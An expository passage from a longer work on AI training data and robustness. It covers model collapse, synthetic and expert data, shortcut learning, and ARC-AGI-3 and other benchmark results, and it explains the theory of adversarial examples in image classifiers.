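Training on a model's output can also make the next model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this effect "model collapse", and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made it widely known.

The process is easiest to follow with a bell curve. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them and throws the measurements away. A program then draws 100 imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. A sample of 100 usually misses the very tall and the very short, so each curve tends to be slightly narrower than the last. On average, the variance after k rounds is:

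variance = original variance × (1 − 1/100)^k

After 100 rounds, the variance in height is 37 percent of the original, and after 500 it is below 1 percent, so the imaginary people are almost the same height. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes the general result that the variance shrinks to zero.

Rare words and facts disappear in a similar way. If a phrase occurs once in a million tokens, there is a 37 percent chance that a million-token sample won't contain it. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the phrase to learn from, and every later generation will lack it too. The web could become such a sample, since OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024.

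But in this example each generation throws away the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that the collapse disappears if synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. A simple model shows why. Suppose each new sample introduces an independent error with variance s. When every generation learns only from the previous one, the errors add up:

total after k generations = k × s

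When every generation learns from everything so far, the newest sample is only one part in k of the data. Its error counts for only 1/k, and the variance for 1/k²:

total after k generations = s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < 1.65 × s

However long this continues, the error stays below twice its starting value. The web is more like the second case, because old pages mostly stay online and developers keep copies of earlier crawls.

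Other theorists are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable on synthetic data alone and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists at least four definitions that researchers have used, including error that grows without limit and outputs that narrow to a few typical ones. A limit on the average error rules out the first, but a model could still lose rare facts.

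Researchers agree more on how to prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which adding new real data in every round prevents it, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) proposes giving real and synthetic examples different weights. Developers already do much of this when they filter, mix and compare their data. Most of the theory also assumes that a model trains on random samples of its predecessor's output, which no competent developer would do. Collapse is therefore a good reason to protect the supply of human text, but developers can still use synthetic text heavily, as they have for the models of 2026.

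### Turning computing power into data

Synthetic data is most useful where a computer can check it, as in the reinforcement learning that Patel describes as manufacturing data. The checker adds information from outside the model, which the model can't do by rewriting its own text. Picking the one correct proof out of 500 attempts supplies about nine bits, since log₂ 500 ≈ 9. That is very little for the computing power used, but it can be information that nobody had before. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who has won.

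*DeepSeek-V4* shows how developers apply this to several skills at once. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, programming or work as an agent. Each specialist trains first on good examples, then through reinforcement learning with rewards designed for its area. DeepSeek then trains a single model to match the specialists' answers. This doesn't require a stronger model to act as the teacher at the start, because reinforcement learning makes each specialist better than the model it started from.

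刘 and 段 argue that programming was the ideal subject for this because public code is plentiful, tests show at once whether it works, and version histories record how programmers developed it. They write that synthetic data multiplies a model's abilities where such checks exist, but often multiplies noise where they don't.

### Work that computers can't mark

Robots lack both recordings to learn from and easy ways to check their attempts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens, but a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they gripped it. Practice is also slow. A language model can attempt a sum a thousand times simultaneously, but a robot needs 33 hours to practice a two-minute chore a thousand times, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt.

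Simulators are faster but, as Sutton objects, they leave things out. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of the Stanford report, reports robot success rates of 89.4 percent in one simulated environment and 12 percent on real household tasks. The tasks probably differ, so simulation accounts for only part of that gap. Companies have started to pay for recordings of people doing tasks instead. Mecka AI has people wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, and sells the data to makers of humanoid robots. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026) reports that investors recently put $60 million into the company.

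Long projects pose a different difficulty because their results arrive slowly. A firm may take two years to learn whether a new product was a good idea. Training a model on 500 such attempts would take a thousand years, or require 500 firms running at once. Developers can reward intermediate steps, such as a clear plan or a finished prototype, but then someone has to know which steps lead to success. 刘 and 段 point out that medicine has the same problem, because the results of a treatment may take years to appear.

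They also describe skills that people have never written down. A medical record contains the diagnosis but not the possibilities the doctor considered and rejected. An experienced factory engineer knows what to check first when a machine fails and whether it is safe to keep production going, but usually nobody records either. A model can't easily learn such skills by trial and error, since a factory can't tolerate the mistakes.

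### What expert data costs

For skills like these, AI companies pay experts to write examples and mark answers. Patel, who doesn't sell such data, estimates that the industry's revenue is billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions. Investors' valuations are consistent with this. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for about 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, which implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company. Snorkel AI, which now sells finished training sets instead of tools for labeling data, was recently valued at over $3.5 billion. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that Snorkel's revenue grew 18-fold in a year.

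Few independent figures exist for the price of an expert-written example, so it is hard to say what teaching a model one profession costs. The total is clearly affordable for skills that many customers need. But expert-written examples will never replace the text used in pre-training, because paying people to write even 70 trillion ordinary words would cost too much.

Companies can get more from an expert's time by asking for rules instead of examples. For a cancer center in New York, specialists working with Snorkel wrote eight rules for sorting patients' records by a type of breast cancer, and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand. The resulting system was right 93 percent of the time. This method works well when experts can explain how they decide. An engineer who can't say why a machine sounds wrong can't write a rule for it, so a model would have to learn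 that skill from recordings or on the job.

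## Whether models cope with the unfamiliar

Developers cannot collect enough data to cover every situation their models will face. Whether a model copes with an unfamiliar situation depends largely on which clues it learned to rely on during training.

### How brittleness arises

Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave the standard explanation in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails in harder or more realistic conditions. For example, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was far more common at some hospitals than others. Developers usually test a network on data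 held back from the same collection, where the shortcut still works, so they don't notice the problem.

A small calculation shows how training can favor the wrong clue. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels, and every cow in its training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program computes a score and answers "cow" if the score is positive:

score = a × shape + b × background

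Shape is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's. Background is +2 for grass and −2 for sand, a stronger signal because it fills more of the picture. The weights on shape (a) and background (b) start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so b grows twice as fast as a. After some training, a might be 1 and b might be 2.

| Photograph | Trained program (a = 1, b = 2) | Program that uses only shape (a = 1, b = 0) |
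|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 + 4 = 5, "cow" | 1, "cow" |
| Camel on sand | −1 − 4 = −5, "camel" | −1, "camel" |
| Cow on a beach | 1 − 4 = −3, "camel" | 1, "cow" |

Both programs classify every training photograph correctly. The one with the shortcut has the lower loss, because its scores are further from zero. Adding photographs of cows on beaches to the training set would remove this shortcut, but it wouldn't remove shortcuts the developer hasn't thought of.

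In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google studied a closely related problem, which they named underspecification. Many different models often fit the training data and the usual tests equally well, so chance differences in training determine which one the developer gets. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more on pixelated ones, and their accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict which would do well on the pixelated ones.

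Language models take shortcuts too. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Many models did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice 44, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

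The best models now handle small changes of this kind much better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of each of 136 elementary questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got all four versions right four times in a row for 98 percent of the questions on arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks. The old weakness hasn't quite gone, though. In about 8 percent of the study's wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a changed detail in a well-known puzzle.

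### Puzzles with rules of their own

Chollet designed ARC-AGI, which he published in 2019, to make memorized answers useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different and needs only basic ideas about objects and geometry. A second version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025 with rules that take several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second.

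Scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark barely rose as models grew larger, from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. But the o3 that OpenAI released a few months later scored no more than 3 percent on the second version, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second.

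Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this progress. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colors, but the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as the benchmark does. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this familiarity. A model writes new puzzles, solves them and trains on the solutions that pass a check, and the developer repeats this until the model has seen millions of puzzles. A test puzzle would then be familiar even if the model had never seen that exact puzzle. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

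### Games without instructions

The third version replaces puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable things such as keys and flowers, so players can't use the everyday knowledge that helped people so much in Dubey's platform game.

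The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and rely mostly on different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

The score measures how many actions a player needs to complete each level:

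level score = (human baseline ÷ actions taken)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight because players must combine what they learned in earlier ones. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports a critic's complaint that ARC Prize chose this method to produce low scores. Squaring does greatly lower the scores of inefficient systems, but it doesn't affect a system that matches the baseline.

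The baseline was originally the second-best result among the people who tried a game, usually about ten. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution. ARC Prize switched to the median player's result. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for one poor result. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, for both people and AI, so they can't explain the large gains that followed.

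"Median player" means the median among those who completed the level. When ARC Prize says people can solve every game, it means that at least two people finished each one. In its table for the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent). So a system that matches the baseline on every level does better than a typical member of the public.

### From under 1 percent to 100

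When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The next models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level needed the real rule, and the model never recovered. This is a very small example of the cow-on-the-beach problem, because the first level could be completed with either the right rule or a wrong one.

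Scores then rose very quickly. The later results came from two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, while the provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | 30.2% |
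| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The best scores come from ARC Prize's results list, and Mowshowitz reported the standard scores for the two November models in his reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also reached 99.1 percent in November, so three companies now have models close to the maximum score.

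In the standard setup, a model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapter keeps that hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. This affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the setting for no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7 percent at maximum effort in the standard setup. In the standard setup, then, the model seems to have struggled mostly with keeping track of what it had worked out.

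People disagree about which scores to compare. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though the two models had used different setups. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, both from the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued that the official test handicapped Sol by discarding its reasoning. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score around 30 percent without that handicap. Astra was a big improvement over Sol on either basis.

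Chollet has long objected to elaborate software around a model because he thinks it contains the intelligence of the people who wrote it. He has a point about software written for particular games. One such program, built at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games, and any developer can use the same features. Human players also keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, and now publishes results both with and without the adapter.

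### What the games measure

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI, even after AI learned to finish the games. The result is strong evidence that the model adapts efficiently, since it learned new rules from less experience of the game than people needed.

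A high score on ARC Prize's games doesn't show that a model was sample-efficient in training, because a model that had already practiced on ten million other games would still get full credit. Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice could get a perfect score, provided the practice carried over to new games. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for its games, but outsiders can't inspect all of a company's training data.

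The score also does not count computing power. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. Like many of the data-saving methods described earlier, Astra reduced the experience it needed by using a lot of computing power.

Astra also mastered each game without any change to its parameters, which supports Brockman's view that memory outside the network can be enough without continual learning. But people spent a median of only about seven minutes on a game, whereas a job lasts for years and would require the adapter's condensed history to preserve far more.

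Chollet had expected a leading model to reach the maximum score in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted the test, but it took six months. He called this "about 2x faster than I anticipated" in a reply quoted in a forum thread that intenex started. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he had brought forward his forecast for AGI, but his "2x faster" remark was only about the benchmark.

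ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change, but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he called the robustness of the model's symbolic world models "THE key question". He expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* tests something quite different from ARC-AGI-3. Its questions are elementary. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote new questions like those behind the embarrassing AI mistakes that people share on social media. They kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed, and wrote four variants of each to form a family. They then kept only families whose original question at least three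 out of four people could solve without tools, and removed any that turned out to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Dropping one variant from each remaining family left 136 families of four questions.

The main score is the share of families in which a model gets all four versions right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, but averaged only 86 percent on this stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable. If a model's mistakes were completely random, an accuracy of 97.8 percent would give:

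0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that accuracy, scored 92.4 percent. It did better than the formula because its mistakes weren't random. It failed about 2 percent of the questions almost every time and was very consistent on the rest. Users can find consistent mistakes in advance through testing more easily than random ones, but asking again won't help.

The table compares several models on this exam and on the three versions of ARC-AGI, using the best listed scores.

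| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Easy questions, single attempts | Easy questions, all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% | 83.6% | 41.6% |

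A model can therefore learn unfamiliar games faster than most people and still give unreliable answers to questions that take a person about a minute. Much of this contrast comes from vision. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this weakness because its designers, who wanted to test reasoning, gave models simple grids of colored cells instead of photographs.

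More reasoning doesn't help much with vision either. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort cut its score on the mathematical and rule-following families from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, but on the vision families only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. A model that misreads a picture can reason at length without detecting the mistake. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

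The failures look more like shared weaknesses than chance errors. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong attempts. The models came from three companies, so the cause is probably something common to how developers build or train them, though Kelly and colleagues don't identify it.

But the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable overall. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, below the best models' single-attempt accuracy. Nobody measured how consistent people are across the variants. If their mistakes on each version were independent, they would get all four versions right, with one attempt at each, only about 68 percent of the time. The true rate could be much higher, since someone who understands one version should usually understand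 the others.

People and models differed most clearly in the kind of mistakes they made. People did worst on logic and mathematics and best on vision, while models showed the opposite pattern. Brittleness here means a fall in performance where people cope easily, so it includes the models' visual errors but not most of their remaining errors in logic. Visual errors also matter a great deal for some jobs. A household robot often has to count partly hidden objects, while a legal assistant rarely does.

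### New results in mathematics

Mathematics offers evidence of another kind, because a model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit from each other, give n − 1 such pairs, and a carefully chosen square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. In his view, for any fixed c above zero, however small, every large enough set of points would satisfy:

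number of pairs < n^(1 + c)

The disproof means that for some fixed c, there are arrangements of as many points as anyone likes that break this limit.

A few weeks later, someone used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Earlier critics often said that deep learning could only fill in the gaps between its training examples. If that is still true, those gaps must contain discoveries that experts had missed for decades.

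These results are new, but mathematics is familiar to the models because their training data covers it well. Its answers can also be tested exactly. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models do well when both conditions are met. ARC Prize took this as a sign that AI's reasoning, unlike a person's, depends on its knowledge of the subject. The results in mathematics don't count against that conclusion, but Astra's success six months later at games designed to be unlike anything else does.

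The famous successes also reveal little about how often models fail. In one benchmark run on 68 mathematical problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two. Across all attempts it solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Few mathematicians could solve any of these problems, so the failures aren't a sign of brittleness, but they show that a list of AI's discoveries leaves out many failed attempts.

### Tests built to find failures

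Models have reached high scores on each version of ARC-AGI faster than on the one before. The first version took about five years, from 2019 until o3's result. Claude Fable 5 scored 89 percent on the second within about 15 months, and GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on the third within six months. Models may be getting better at handling anything new, or companies may be getting faster at preparing them for each new format.

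The evidence is mixed. ARC Prize's list shows that Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on the first version of its test and 81.7 percent on the second, which use grid puzzles, but only 2.6 percent on the third, which uses games. Being good at the puzzles clearly doesn't guarantee that a model can learn new games. But the private games have little in common with the public ones, so the leading models must have learned something more general than how to play particular games. Most plausibly, brittleness has become much less common where the input is text or symbols and the rules are fixed. It remains common in vision, and these tests provide little evidence about open-ended work.

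Near-zero scores on a new benchmark can also exaggerate the problem. ARC Prize designs each version around what current AI does badly, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often a model would fail on unfamiliar tasks that weren't chosen to expose them.

Erdil's forecast that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027 suggests a better test. Nobody assembled Steam's catalog to defeat AI, and the games vary too much for an AI developer to succeed by preparing for a single format. Many also have detailed moving images and take dozens of hours to finish. Researchers could randomly pick games released after a model's training ended and compare its progress with that of people playing for the first time.

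## Why adversarial examples persist

A random sample of new games would measure how often a model fails by chance, but not how well it holds up against someone looking for its weakest point. Researchers have mostly studied that kind of search on image classifiers, where they can define it exactly.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a small change δ to an image x to make the classifier get it wrong. No color value may change by more than ε, which is usually 8/255, or about 3 percent of the full range of brightness. Mathematicians call the largest change to any single value the max norm of δ. They call the set of allowed images a ball around x, although with this norm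 it is shaped like a box.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right for every allowed δ. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these four failed. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers this way.

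### Many small changes that add up

In 2014 three Google researchers gave a simple explanation of how such small changes could matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight by ε and raise every input with a negative weight by ε. All the small effects then push the same way, and the total falls by:

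ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With m = 0.1, n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the total falls by about 9.6. An image that scored +5, a confident "cat", now scores −4.6.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their combined effect grows with the square root of n, so they would typically move the score by only about 0.17. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still fail under attack. The attacker's advantage also grows with the size of the image. With 150,528 inputs, a common size for larger classifiers, an attacker could move the score 49 times as far if the weights stayed the same size.

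A deep network isn't linear, but an attacker can calculate how its loss changes with each input and treat those slopes as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits, using a larger ε that still left the digits easy for people to read. The network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. When they also trained it on altered digits, the error rate fell to 17.9 percent. Adding random noise to the training digits instead left the rate between 86 and 91 percent, as expected from the canceling effect.

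Goodfellow and colleagues stress that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it isn't unique to deep learning. They also point out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists these attacks, but ordinary training doesn't favor such a function.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is incomplete. It depends on networks being almost linear close to an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Attacks that take many small steps and recalculate the slopes each time also work better than a single step, which would be surprising if the network were linear. Even if many faint changes can add up, it is unclear why networks respond to faint patterns that people don't notice.

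### Useful patterns that people don't see

One possible answer is that the patterns are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number that can be calculated from an image, such as how furry it looks. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the average value of the feature is zero. Then, roughly:

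the feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above 0

it is also robust if the average stays above 0 when an attacker picks the worst δ for each image

Here f is a single feature, not the whole classifier. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful. If a faint texture happens to be more common in photographs of cats, using it lowers the loss, just as using ears does. The texture is like the grass that helped a program recognize cows, except that it keeps working on new photographs from the same source and fails only when an attacker reverses it.

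To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label at random for each photograph in a training set, then altered the photograph slightly so that a standard network gave it that label. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that the network answered "cat", then labeled it "cat", even though it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

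| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs with new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The network must have learned mostly from the alterations, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Traces of visible features may account for a little of the 63.3 percent, but they can't explain the result in the last row, where the fixed rule might turn every dog into a cat. The visible features there consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the network still did much better than chance.

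This also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another trained separately. Both have probably learned the same faint patterns.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. This is good evidence against the strongest claim about deep learning's limits, that every neural network is inherently vulnerable. Vulnerability depends heavily on the data and on what training rewards. But the experiment needed a robust network to begin with, so it doesn't offer an easy way to make one.

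Faint features are probably not the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use them and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. So a network that ignored every faint but useful pattern might still have some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

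### What robustness costs

If faint patterns are useful, a network that ignores them should lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial problem.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 percent of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts y barely better than chance, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as y about 99.9 percent of the time.

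An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, so their average nearly always has the wrong sign. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

| What the classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

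Tsipras and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible classifier on this problem. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and e is the classifier's ordinary error rate, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ e × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, e. A classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can therefore get at most 19 percent under attack, and one with 96 percent can get at most 76 percent. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the classification problem itself.

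The proof depends on three assumptions: the strong feature is sometimes wrong, the attacker can reverse every weak one, and the examples contain no other useful information. If all three hold, no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. They may not all hold for real photographs. Human vision is some evidence that they don't, since people recognize cats accurately and rarely notice changes this small. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

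Existing networks do show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that the best classifiers get nearly 100 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, while their own, much more robust one gets 93.7 percent. That loss of accuracy would be acceptable for many uses. The bigger problem is that the robust classifier still gets only 73.7 percent of adversarial images right.

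### How much of image space a network calls a cat

A recent theory starts from the set of images that a network would call a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as every image that it assigns to that category with high confidence, usually above 90 percent:

{x : p(cat | x) > 0.9}

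To explore this set, they start with an image of random static and adjust it step by step until the network is confident that it shows a cat. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like static to a person. Repeating this from many starting points gives a cloud of images, and they estimate how many dimensions the cloud fills:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the cloud in one direction. If the cloud spreads equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives 3² ÷ 3 = 3.

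An ordinary network had 94.8 percent accuracy but no robust accuracy. The images it confidently assigned to one category filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one category filled about 10. A second method, based on the distances between neighboring images, gave about 20 dimensions for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's images. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently classifies vastly more images as cats than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment".

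The gap appears in larger photographs as well as tiny images. On the larger photographs, a standard network's cloud filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs themselves. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had a similar gap. Its cloud for "a photo of a bedroom" was no smaller than its cloud for a meaningless string of letters.

A set that spreads in almost every direction should pass close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately:

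(D − d) ÷ 6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term covers the dimensions it has, and is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough.

For d = 20 and D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the distance between two random images. When the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the distance in a simulation fell to about 50. (The formula gives only about 11 in this case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a perfect ball.)

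Even 50 is too far for the usual attack, which moves an image by a squared distance of only about 3 when it changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates why a set with more dimensions comes closer to every image, but it doesn't explain why attacks within the usual limit succeed.

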